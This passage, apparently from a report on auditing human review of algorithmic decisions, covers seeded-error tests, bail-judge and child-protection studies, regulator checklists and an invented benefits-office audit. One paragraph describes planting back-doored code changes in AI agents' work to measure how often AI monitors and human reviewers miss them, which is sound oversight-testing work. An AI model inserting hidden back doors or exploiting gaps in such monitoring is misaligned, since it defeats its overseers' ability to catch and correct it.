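Most organisations can't seed 1,000 errors, but a small number is enough to show when reviewers miss nearly all of them. If reviewers catch a share *d* of seeded errors, the chance that they miss 30 in a row is (1 − *d*)^30. If *d* is 10%, that chance is about 4%, so catching none of 30 puts the detection rate below about 10% with 95% confidence. Catching around half of the 30 gives a much less precise estimate.

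| Seeded errors caught | Estimated detection rate | 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0% | Below 10% |
| 3 of 30 | 10% | 2–27% |
| 15 of 30 | 50% | 31–69% |
| 50 of 100 | 50% | 40–60% |
| 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% | 12–16% |

The calculation treats each seed as an independent trial. But if ten reviewers receive three seeds each, a reviewer who misses one is likely to miss the others, so the true uncertainty is wider than the table shows. Three seeds also can't show much about one person. A team that catches half of its seeds might consist of ten people who each catch half, or of five who catch them all and five who catch none.

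Someone can make a seed by changing one thing in a closed case with a settled answer. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, sets out steps that also suit human reviewers: establish the right answer independently, keep a verified copy, introduce a single known error, and compare how people perform when they know they are checking for errors with how they perform in a neutral condition. If reviewers catch 20% of the seeds on a normal day and 70% when told to look for errors, they have the ability but don't usually use it, and the organisation should examine their caseloads and incentives. If they catch 25% even when they are looking, they probably lack the necessary information or skill.

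Where test flaws are planted in the process also matters. At companies that develop advanced AI, other AI systems monitor much of AI agents' work and pass suspicious items to a person. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, across all of this work and measuring the share that both the monitors and the people miss. It reports that nobody has yet published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

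Suppose the monitors flag 80 of 100 planted flaws and people confirm 60 of those. A test of the human queue alone would show a detection rate of 75%, but 40 of the 100 flaws would get through unless someone happened to notice one of the 20 that no monitor flagged. The paper also recommends timing each step from the agent's action to the repair, since a reviewer might catch a back door only after an attacker has used it.

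### Where seeded errors mislead

If seeded errors are easier to spot than real ones, the test will overstate how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose 80% of real errors are subtle and reviewers catch 10% of them, while the other 20% are glaring and reviewers catch 90%. The true detection rate is 26%, but a test with equal numbers of each kind would give 50%. An organisation can avoid this by seeding copies of errors found through appeals or fresh decisions, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Appeals alone are a poor guide to those proportions, because people seldom appeal against an error they can't see.

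Much of the published research has the same weakness. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, notes that most empirical work on oversight consists of controlled studies with artificial checking tasks. Placing a seed in the normal queue, among normal distractions, at least improves on that.

Reviewers also learn to recognise seeded files. They may notice that these files have no telephone number or always arrive on Mondays, and tell their colleagues. The organisation can check for this by comparing the detection rate for seeds with the rate for real errors, which it finds by deciding cases afresh. If reviewers catch 80% of the seeds and 20% of the real errors, they have probably learned to spot seeds. They may also start to override anything that looks odd, which raises both *d* and *f*. To detect this, the organisation should include some equally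 odd cases in which the recommendation is right.

Telling staff that there will be seeded faults, without saying when, is fairer than complete secrecy, but it changes what the test measures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends seeded faults partly because they keep reviewers in the habit of checking. If they do, the test measures how reviewers perform when they know they are being tested, and their detection rate may fall again when the seeding stops. An organisation has to rely on old cases to find out how its reviewers performed before the programme.

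The most serious objection to seeding is that it can hurt people. If a reviewer accepts a seeded recommendation to stop someone's benefit, the payment must not stop. Anthropic avoided the problem by changing only what the testers saw. An office can use invented applicants or altered copies of closed cases and block the resulting decisions before they take effect. It should first test the block with a decision it knows is harmless. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* recommends planting anomalies only where this does not affect individuals or impair the operators' work. In an emergency department, reviewing even a harmless seeded case takes a doctor away from patients, so a simulation outside working hours is better.

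Another limitation of invented applicants is that reviewers can't phone them for more information. A conscientious reviewer who calls about a missing payslip will either discover the test or reach a colleague posing as the applicant. Seeded cases therefore work well for errors that show in the file, but poorly for errors that only private information could reveal.

### When nobody knows the right answer

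Some recommendations are forecasts, and it is hard to say when a forecast was wrong. Dribia Data Research compared RisCanvi's risk levels with what inmates later did. On the full version of the scale for violent reoffending, 72% of inmates who reoffended had not been rated high-risk, and 10% of those who did not reoffend had been rated high-risk. About 7% reoffended, so roughly 14% of the ratings turned out to be wrong.

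Most of the cases in this figure were not errors that anyone could have found at the time. If 100 inmates each have a 10% chance of reoffending, about ten will do so, and a validator who accepted a low rating for all 100 made no mistake. Putting the figure into the bound with an override rate of 5% would imply that validators corrected at most about 35% of the errors, but it would count these cases as errors they missed. Outcomes can show whether the ratings are accurate on average, but not which ones a careful person should have changed.

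For decisions that rest on judgement, an organisation can seed errors only in cases where several experts independently reach the same answer. The resulting detection rate applies only to clear errors, and the organisation should report it that way.

Another test doesn't require knowing the correct risk level. Each of a set of closed files is shown to some reviewers with the recommendation "high risk" and to others, chosen at random, with "low risk". If 90% accept "high" and 90% accept "low", the shares add up to 180%, so in at least 80% of cases the reviewer would have accepted either recommendation. The reviewers are then contributing very little. If 60% accept "high" and 55% accept "low", that minimum falls to 15%, and the reviewers may be forming their own views, though the test can't show whether those views are any good.

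### Review times, trends and differences between reviewers

Logs contain other signals that take no extra work to collect. None of them measures *d*, but they can show where to look. Very short review times are strong evidence that nobody read the file, as in the Cigna case, but long ones prove little. A better check is to compare review times for short and long files. A reviewer who spends 40 seconds on a file whether it has two pages or 30 probably isn't reading the long ones.

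Changes in speed are harder to interpret. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display that set out a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions helped people find the agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. A manager might have mistaken the shorter times for carelessness, or the greater confidence for improved accuracy.

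A trend in the override rate can likewise have several causes. The share of permission prompts that Claude Code users rejected fell from 7% to 3% during 2026. Users may have become less attentive, Claude may have proposed fewer bad commands, or Anthropic may have counted differently. An organisation that also tracks *e* can rule out some explanations. Suppose an update halves a tool's error rate from 10% to 5%. If *d* stays at 60% and *f* at 2%, the override rate should fall from 7.8% to 4.9%. If it stays at 7.8%, reviewers must be overriding a larger share of right recommendations, because even catching every error would only bring the rate to 6.9% with *f* at 2%.

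Differences between reviewers are most informative when the office assigns cases at random, because everyone then faces the same *e* and a large gap in override rates must come from *d* or *f*. Without random assignment, the gap may only reflect differences in the cases. For example, emergency doctors overrode 4% of the gene-based painkiller alerts and rheumatologists overrode 57%. But doctors overrode 60% of the alerts for patients with a previous painkiller of this type on record and only about 4% of the others. If rheumatologists see more patients who already take these drugs, that could explain much of the gap.

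More encouragingly, the same data show that doctors overrode a smaller share of alerts for patients at greater risk. They overrode 39% of the alerts for patients who break the drugs down somewhat slowly and 30% for those who break them down very slowly. Doctors who dismissed every alert, or overrode at random, would show no such difference. Other organisations can make the same comparison if their software grades its recommendations by seriousness or confidence.

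Override counts from small samples can also mislead. A reviewer who overrides 5% of cases in the long run will typically override between about four and 16 in a batch of 200. If one reviewer overrides five cases and another overrides 15 in batches that size, chance alone may explain the difference.

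## Whether overrides make decisions better

A reviewer who can change the outcome may make it worse, because she may override right recommendations as well as wrong ones. If the software is good, many more of its recommendations are right than wrong, so she has more chances to make a decision worse than to improve one.

With the symbols used earlier, she corrects *e* × *d* of all recommendations and spoils (1 − *e*) × *f*. If both kinds of mistake do equal harm, her overrides improve decisions only when

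*d* ÷ *f* > (1 − *e*) ÷ *e*

When 10% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer's overrides make decisions better overall only if she is more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. When 1% are wrong, she has to be more than 99 times as likely. The table shows the results over 1,000 cases for a reviewer who overrides 60% of wrong recommendations and 2% of right ones.

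| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors she corrects | Errors she introduces | Effect on wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 18 | 42 fewer |
| 5% | 30 | 19 | 11 fewer |
| 1% | 6 | 20 | 14 more |

The reviewer's overrides correct as many errors as they introduce when about 3% of the AI's recommendations are wrong. If a few software updates bring the error rate below that, an override right that helped when the organisation bought the software can do harm, even if the reviewer is as careful as ever. The threshold also depends on how much damage each kind of mistake does. If a missed error does ten times as much damage as a mistaken override, the reviewer is still worth having when only 1% of recommendations are wrong.

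The clinicians in the knee study passed this test comfortably, correcting about 480 of the AI's roughly 720 errors and introducing about 50 of their own. The researchers could count these errors because they knew which ligaments were torn, and few other fields have such a clear answer to check decisions against.

### Bail judges against the algorithm

It is particularly hard to tell whether overrides improve court decisions. Albright showed that a recommendation can make bail judges more lenient, but not whether their decisions improved. Court records show what happened after a judge released someone against the algorithm's advice, but if she jailed someone the algorithm would have released, they can't show what would have happened had that person been released.

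Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) found a way to fill this gap in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Their 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, from October 2016 to March 2020. The city's tool adds up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions, without machine learning, and converts the totals into risk scores from 1 to 6. It recommends detention only for defendants with the highest score for new crime, about 16% of cases. Judges could override the tool for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations.

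Comparing raw rates of misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) would be unfair to lenient judges, who take on more risk by releasing more people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared her results with those of the 85% whom the algorithm rated safest. A judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does gets the same results, even if she is more lenient than its designers. She can do better or worse only if she disagrees with it about which defendants are risky.

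This comparison still requires the misconduct rate of defendants whom the algorithm would have released but the judge jailed. Within each shift, the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and their results show roughly how that whole group behaves when free. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against that judge's release rate, extended the trend to a release rate of 100%, and repeated this for different scores. Without the near-random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumed about the jailed defendants.

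Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% did better. Overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of defendants at random.

The comparison with chance is the most surprising of these results and the least certain. Its standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 97%. The 90% figure is more certain because its standard error is six points and it barely changes when the researchers use more cautious methods to fill in the missing outcomes.

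Aims other than low misconduct are unlikely to explain the judges' performance, since the law in this city lets judges consider a fact only if it bears on the risk of misconduct. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only violent crime or weighted each offence by its cost to society. In a field with several legitimate aims, such as sentencing, researchers using the same method could mistake a difference in values for a lack of skill.

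### What the better judges did

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the worse ones. The researchers separated the judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm from the rest. On average, the weaker group raised misconduct by 3.5 points and the stronger group lowered it by 1.5. Yet both groups overrode at similar risk scores and for defendants who looked much alike on the facts the algorithm used.

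Stronger and weaker judges differed in how they used private information, meaning details in the report on each defendant that the algorithm ignored. These included his address and whether a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim. Weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They gave too little weight to aggravating factors, which did predict it. They were also about ten percentage points more likely to set money bail, although the report contained no information about what the defendant could afford. Stronger judges more often attached conditions such as supervision or measures against drug and alcohol abuse.

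Weaker judges also overreacted to dramatic cases. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts. Stronger judges' release rate barely changed. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the weaker ones attached more importance to race, and the stronger ones to mental health, substance abuse and money.

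Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on what separates the groups is only suggestive. But their findings weaken the most common argument for human review, which is that people have facts the algorithm lacks. These judges had such facts, and most of them still made worse decisions than the algorithm.

### A trial in which the judge did better

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, suggests the opposite. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studied the Public Safety Assessment, a scoring tool that uses a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history. In each of 1,891 first-arrest cases, chance determined whether the judge saw the tool's recommendation before choosing between cash bail and release on a signature.

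Randomisation partly solves the problem of missing outcomes. Both groups of cases should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge correctly releases a larger share of these people in one group, she must be imposing needless bail on a correspondingly smaller share. Researchers can therefore measure the change in needless bail without knowing how much of it there was.

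The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in slightly more than 30% of cases when she had not seen it. Seeing it raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change her error rate. On their own, the tool and Llama 3, an older language model that Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same facts, would each have imposed needless cash bail more often than she did. The researchers found the judge clearly preferable to the tool if one needless bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as one release followed by a new crime. If needless bail counts for less, neither is clearly preferable. They present these interim results as an illustration of their method.

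The two studies can both be right, because an algorithm may rank people well and still recommend too much detention. Suppose 20 of 100 defendants would commit a crime if released. An algorithm could rank those 20 as the highest risks and still recommend detaining 50 people, including 30 who would not have committed a crime.

| Who decides | People detained | Detained needlessly | Released and commit a crime | Total errors |
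|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm with its own cut-off | 40 | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Judge | 20 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Algorithm with the judge's detention rate | 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The judge does better than the algorithm at its current cut-off, as in the Wisconsin comparison, but worse once the cut-off is set so that both detain the same number of people, as in the comparison by Angelova and colleagues. An organisation that finds its reviewers improving on the software should therefore check whether most of their overrides go in the same direction. If they do, changing the cut-off might improve decisions more than the reviewers can. The tools and courts also differed between the two studies, so the cut-off may not explain the whole disagreement.

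### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

In child protection, a technical fault created conditions close to those of a test with deliberately planted errors. Since August 2016, the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a statistical model that uses county records to score each report from 1 to 20. A call screener recommends whether to investigate the family, and a supervisor decides.

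When the model put a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the software marked the report as a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, investigation was only the default, and staff could close the report without one if a supervisor approved. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) states that staff followed the default in 61% of such reports between December 2016 and November 2018. They departed from it much more often than staff in the Polish job centres did, even though they needed a supervisor's approval.

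For a time, the software misread some database entries as zero and so displayed wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and looked at what staff had done. Staff overrode the mandatory label, by not investigating, on 34% of all reports that carried it and 43% of those that should not have carried it.

The difference is fairly modest, and staff still followed more than half of the wrong labels. Some of those investigations may have been justified, because a caller can describe something alarming about a family whose records look harmless.

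Staff did better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Investigators then accepted more than half of the underrated families for services, compared with 15% of the others. This is a useful check because investigators could not simply have been agreeing with the score. They never see it, according to the department's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024).

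De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why staff could compensate for the fault. Staff could hear the call and open the original records, which still held the correct information, and they had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The county will lose that experience as it hires people who have always worked with a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) reports that senior screeners chose to investigate more often than junior ones for reports with the same characteristics and score. Experience evidently affects how people use the tool, but this comparison does not show whose decisions were better.

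It is also unclear whether staff were more accurate than the tool overall. One research team first calculated that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, against 46.5% for staff who used it. The county then supplied corrected data and advised different exclusions. With those changes, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues' *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) put the tool at 48.4% and staff at 50.4%. The researchers no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate. If an auditor finds a difference of a few points, it may also reverse when the data or exclusions change.

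Their finding about race still held after the correction. The tool alone would have selected 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children for investigation, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Staff who used the tool selected 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. One reason may be that staff discounted old facts. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by the researchers, quotes a worker who thought that a prison term ten years ago had no bearing on the present.

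The tool-only figures describe a system that nobody intended to run. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) instead compares decisions before and after the county introduced the tool, which two of the three researchers helped to develop. They found that the gap between Black and white children narrowed by 3.3 percentage points for investigations and by 1.7 points for removals from home within three months, about half of the earlier gap. Unnecessary investigations and missed cases, which they judged by later removals, became less common for both groups.

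These studies suggest that staff using the tool treated the two groups more equally than either the staff or the tool would have alone. But the racial gap narrowed mostly among high-risk reports, for which the software makes investigation the default, so making some overrides harder may have contributed to the improvement. Rittenhouse and colleagues also discuss a randomised trial by Grimon and Mills in which giving child-protection workers access to a risk score reduced hospital stays for injured children. The results suggested that the score freed workers to concentrate on other details of the allegation, a benefit that counting overrides would not measure.

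Staff were less content with the tool. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors at the county office. After five years, many still regarded the tool as a source of tension. Staff knew that it predicted something different from what they were trying to decide. They also described organisational pressures and incentives that affected how much they relied on it, so some of the 61% agreement may reflect what they thought the organisation expected.

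### Prejudice, uptake and teams

An override can also make a decision less fair if the reviewer is more biased than the AI. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for the European Commission's research service with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. With the fair AI, their choices were less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still affected which suggestions they changed. Letting reviewers override freely protects people from a biased algorithm only if the reviewers are less biased than it is.

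Some organisations offer an override mainly to get staff or customers to accept the software. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an online experiment in which 66% of participants preferred an algorithm's recommendations to equally accurate human ones when they had to delegate the decision completely. Letting participants adjust the recommendation raised that share by seven percentage points. Their adjustments made the final decisions less accurate, partly because participants were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was far off.

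Whether that is worthwhile depends on what people would have used instead. Suppose an algorithm errs in 10% of cases and unaided people err in 20%. If 66% of staff use the algorithm unchanged and the rest decide unaided, the overall error rate is 13.4%. If 73% use it because they are allowed to adjust it, the overall rate is lower only if their adjusted decisions err in less than about 11% of cases, one percentage point more than the algorithm alone.

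The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combining the two tended to help when people alone did better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone did better.

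Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2025), McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues gave 20 doctors 302 difficult published cases. A Google language model working alone included the right diagnosis in its list of ten possibilities 59.1% of the time. Doctors scored 44.4% with ordinary search tools and 51.7% with the model, so the model helped them, but they would have done better still by copying its list.

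The doctors worked from written case reports, so they had no patient to examine and no private information to add. One would expect a human to contribute least in that setting. However, the knee clinicians also worked from records and scans, and they improved on their AI considerably. Since doctors don't consistently make an AI's decisions better or worse, an organisation has to measure the effect in its own setting.

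### Is a nominal override the safer one?

If most overrides do harm, an employer might conclude that the safest override right is one nobody uses. The reviewer's signature would reassure the public, and the software's better decision would stand. The harm from real discretion is not trivial. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating release decisions in one city, while keeping the judges' existing release rates, would prevent about 300 cases of misconduct a year.

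But this is an argument for automation, and a nominal override is a poor form of automation. The organisation pays a reviewer who adds nothing and may take the blame for the software's errors. The person affected by the decision believes that someone considered the case, and so may never use the rights that European and British law give people over automated decisions. Even someone who accepts the premise about accuracy should therefore prefer an openly automated decision with notice and a proper appeal, which would be just as accurate as a nominal override and more honest.

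The premise is also too broad, because reviewers differ in skill. An organisation that could tell the good reviewers from the bad could keep the good ones' overrides and restrict or retrain the rest. Skill persists over time. A bail judge whose results were one percentage point worse relative to the algorithm in the first half of her cases was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

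It is much harder to tell whether a particular judge belongs to the stronger group. The average judge in the study had about 610 cases and released about 500 of those defendants. When the misconduct rate is near 15%, chance alone can move a judge's result by three percentage points either way, which is more than the average harm from overrides. The only background trait that predicted performance was a career in law enforcement, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to belong to the stronger group. Taking discretion away from individual judges on this evidence would be rash. Teaching all judges what the stronger group focuses on seems more promising, although nobody has yet shown that it works.

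Another reply is that algorithms cannot detect some errors, and only a person will catch them. Allegheny's model, for example, could not detect that the inputs behind its faulty scores were wrong. An average over all overrides can hide this benefit. Suppose ten of 1,000 recommendations rest on faulty data, and a reviewer corrects eight of them. She also makes 30 other overrides on general judgement, ten of them right and 20 wrong. In total she corrects 18 errors and introduces 20, so her discretion looks harmful. If she could override only when she found a fault in the data, she would correct eight errors and introduce none.

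Restricting overrides to certain grounds is therefore an attractive compromise, but it depends on someone foreseeing the grounds. Allegheny County discovered the fault in its tool only some time after introducing it, so the fault could not have been on a list of permitted grounds. Staff only thought that the score didn't fit the family. A rule strict enough to exclude the weaker bail judges' hunches might have excluded that judgement too. The range of such errors may also shrink, because developers can give the algorithm the facts that skilled reviewers use, as Angelova and colleagues propose.

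Both of these replies depend on accuracy. If an organisation measured its reviewers properly and found that none of them improved on the software, even in the cases where they should have an advantage, it would have to give up both.

The claim that people are owed a decision-maker who can listen does not depend on overrides making decisions more accurate. A man who may go to jail tonight can reasonably want to explain himself to someone who can understand him, answer him and change her mind. On this view, he has a complaint if nobody hears him, even when the algorithm's decision is right. Better software does not weaken the claim, but it does mean that honouring it sacrifices more accuracy. Some of the resulting harm falls on other people, such as the victims of crimes that a more accurate decision would have prevented. How much accuracy to give up is a moral question, and the answer may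 differ between settings; few patients, for example, would accept a missed tumour in order to be heard by a radiologist.

Anyone who relies on this claim has to ensure that the decision-maker listens. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail, usually for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked him nothing. The judge had full power to override the algorithm but hardly listened to him. An automated decision followed by an appeal to someone with time to question him might have served him better. But if he is owed a hearing before he loses his liberty, the judge has to hear him before deciding.

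## Auditing an override right, and what to do when it fails

An audit combines these measurements for one organisation so that its managers can decide whether the override right needs to change. This example uses an invented benefits office and invented figures. The office's software recommends granting or refusing each claim, and 12 caseworkers formally decide. Each caseworker has six hours a day for casework, and together they handle 1,440 recommendations a day, 960 to grant a benefit and 480 to refuse one.

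### An audit from start to finish

The auditor starts with the rules and finds little wrong. Caseworkers may override any recommendation without a supervisor's approval, and nobody's pay depends on agreeing with the software. However, a screen on the wall shows how many cases each person has closed that day.

He then works out the time budget. The office has 4,320 minutes a day, or three minutes per case. Experienced staff who assess sample files without a deadline need four minutes to read one, and an override takes another ten. Reading every file properly would take 96 hours a day, but the office has only 72. The formula for the highest sustainable override rate gives a negative number, so caseworkers must be skimming or skipping files even if they override nothing.

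To find out how often the software is wrong, he asks experienced colleagues to decide 600 random recent cases from scratch. They find 48 wrong recommendations, or 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 10%. According to the log, caseworkers override 1.2% of recommendations. Even if every override corrected an error, they would be correcting only 15% of the errors.

Over several weeks, he also seeds the queue with 40 errors copied from those in the sample, and blocks the resulting decisions. Staff catch four, a detection rate of 10%, with an interval from about 3% to 24%, though the override rate makes the top of that range unlikely. In the sample of real cases, caseworkers had overridden five of the 48 wrong recommendations, so the seeded errors were probably about as hard to spot as real ones.

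| Out of 1,000 recommendations | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 80 |
| Overrides | 12 |
| Overrides that correct an error | 8 |
| Overrides that introduce an error | 4 |
| Errors that pass | 72 |
| Wrong final decisions | 76 |

About two thirds of the overrides correct an error, so these caseworkers show reasonable judgement when they override. They are about 23 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, and at this error rate overrides improve decisions overall if that ratio is above 11.5. But they override so rarely that nine in ten errors go uncorrected. The review takes 72 hours of work a day and results in about six fewer wrong decisions a day than the software would make alone.

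The two-thirds figure is uncertain because it depends on the detection rate. If the true rate were 3%, only a fifth of the overrides would correct an error. The auditor can check the figure by having colleagues decide 100 overridden cases afresh, mixed with other cases so that none of them knows which were overridden.

He still doesn't know why staff miss so much, so he runs two more tests with new seeds. In one, caseworkers do their normal work but can flag a doubtful recommendation anonymously with one click, and a colleague does the ten minutes of follow-up. They flag 10 of 40 errors. In the other, they work in a quiet room with as much time as they need, on 40 wrong recommendations mixed with 160 right ones. They catch 24 of the 40 errors and wrongly override one of the 160 right recommendations. With samples this small, the difference between four and ten could be chance, but 24 is too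 far from four for chance to explain. Lack of time is probably the main problem. The 60% catch rate is likely to be optimistic, though, because the caseworkers knew about the test and errors were more common in it than in ordinary work.

### Two official tools without a pass mark

The managers will want to know whether 10% is acceptable. Two regulators have published tools for judging human review, and neither gives a figure.

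The EDPS checklist of May 2026, written for EU institutions, covers most of what the auditor did. It includes a maximum workload per shift, injected anomalies, samples of both positive and negative decisions, and indicators such as the error detection rate and override frequency. It also contains useful items he left out. Organisations should periodically test how staff decide without the software and record how often they disagree with each other. After a failure, they should look for the root cause, not a scapegoat. Staff should also be able to halt the whole system without risking reprisals if they suspect a general fault. Without that option, a caseworker in the invented office who sees her fifth wrong income figure of the morning can only override each case, while her colleagues go on accepting the same mistake.

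But an office can meet nearly every item on the checklist and still fail. It could define the detection rate as an indicator, measure it at 10% and report that to management. A quota of 120 cases a day would count as a maximum workload, even if nobody can read 120 files in a day. The checklist's only figure for sampling is 10% of decision logs, given as an example. In this office that means 144 cases a day and almost ten hours of reading. An office with 50 decisions a day would check five, although the precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of cases sampled, not their share of the total.

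The EDPS describes the checklist as a self-assessment, not a formal test of compliance, but is firm that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm should not go into production until the problem is fixed. It doesn't define "frequent". An office could also misapply the rule by counting how often staff intervene instead of how often they need to. Here, staff intervene 12 times in 1,000 cases, which looks reassuring, but they would need to intervene 80 times.

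*Meaningful Human Intervention*, a March 2025 consultation document from the Dutch regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, consists mostly of questions, and the regulator states that it is not a checklist. The questions cover how long reviewers have, whether they must complete a minimum number of cases a day, and whether they suffer for going against the algorithm. To estimate how long a review takes, the regulator suggests going through the process several times with the reviewers, on synthetic data if necessary. It also suggests having reviewers make some decisions without the algorithm, and warns that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to question the algorithm. That warning also applies to the auditor's seeded errors, which are a form of monitoring.

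The regulator says there is no ideal amount of time because it depends on the context. Some respondents wanted more certainty. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), the regulator's summary of the responses, records requests to clarify the document's legal status. The regulator published a final version that July. According to Digital Policy Alert's short summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), the final guidance still refers to manageable workloads and to monitoring override rates. It leaves open when a result counts as a "decision" and when it affects someone substantially, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

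The office has to set its own threshold, preferably before it sees the results, because a detection rate that would do for parking permits might be intolerable for disability benefits. It can start from the harm that missed errors would do. If errors are equally common among grants and refusals, the software wrongly recommends about 38 refusals a day. If managers decide that at most ten of these may reach claimants, they need a detection rate of 74%. Even the caseworkers in the quiet room didn't reach that rate, so the office would have to improve the software as well as the review.

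### The office's options

The next table compares the office's options. It assumes that caseworkers catch 60% of errors when they have enough time, as in the quiet room, and 25% when overriding is easier but time is still short. It also assumes that one refused claimant in ten appeals, that every justified appeal succeeds, and that deciding a claim without the software takes 15 minutes.

| Option | Caseworkers needed | Wrong refusals corrected per day, of 38 | Wrong grants corrected per day, of 77 |
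|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the present review | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Make overrides easier | 12 | 10 | 19 |
| Review only the refusals | 12 | 23 | 0 |
| Add staff and read every file | 20 | 23 | 46 |
| Automate everything, with appeals | 12 or fewer | 4 | 0 |
| Stop using the software | 60 | Depends on how well staff decide alone | Depends on how well staff decide alone |

Making overrides easier costs almost nothing. The office could take down the screen, fill in part of the override form automatically and tell staff that nobody will hold a reasonable override against them. What staff are told in training also matters. The Dutch regulator cites a Polish job-centre employee who recalled a trainer, who had helped design the profiling tool, warning staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". But if overrides took four minutes instead of ten, the office would save only about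 four seconds per case at the present override rate, and each file needs another minute. Making overrides easier is a sensible addition to any option that keeps reviewers, but it is not enough by itself.

Adding staff is the obvious remedy for a lack of time. Caseworkers need 4.8 minutes per case to read every file and have time to correct every error, so the office needs 20 caseworkers, eight more than it has. Together, the eight new caseworkers would add 48 hours of work a day, and the office would correct about 58 more errors, or one for every 50 minutes added. That seems worthwhile if an error can leave a family without income for months. But caseworkers who have skimmed files for years may keep skimming them. Before hiring anyone, the office could cut three caseworkers' loads from 120 cases a day each to 75 for a month and see whether they catch more seeded errors.

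### Reviewing only the refusals

If the office reviews only the 480 recommended refusals, each gets nine minutes instead of three. Reading them all and making the overrides would take about 36 hours, half the time available. Caseworkers could spend the rest phoning claimants about missing documents to get the private information that the file lacks.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) supports this kind of design. It describes case-by-case control as the strongest but slowest form of oversight, which turns into rubber-stamping when volumes are high. It recommends reserving this control for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. In an example close to this office's situation, the EDPS paper on human oversight says a welfare system should recognise files that don't fit its criteria, such as income records that conflict with what the claimant declared,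 and hand them to a person.

The 960 grants would then be solely automated decisions. A public office in the EU would normally need a law that authorises them, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advised in 2024 that such a process must itself take the citizen's interests into account and always be open and explainable to them. The office's current position is hardly better, because when nine in ten errors pass review, it would have trouble showing a court that its caseworkers are meaningfully involved in any of the 1,440 decisions.

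Wrong grants also do harm, because the public pays for them and claimants may have to return money they have already spent. Some grants are partly refusals, because the software awards less than the person claimed, and those belong with the cases that staff review. The office could check a random 100 of the remaining grants each day, which would take about seven hours and show whether wrong grants were becoming more common.

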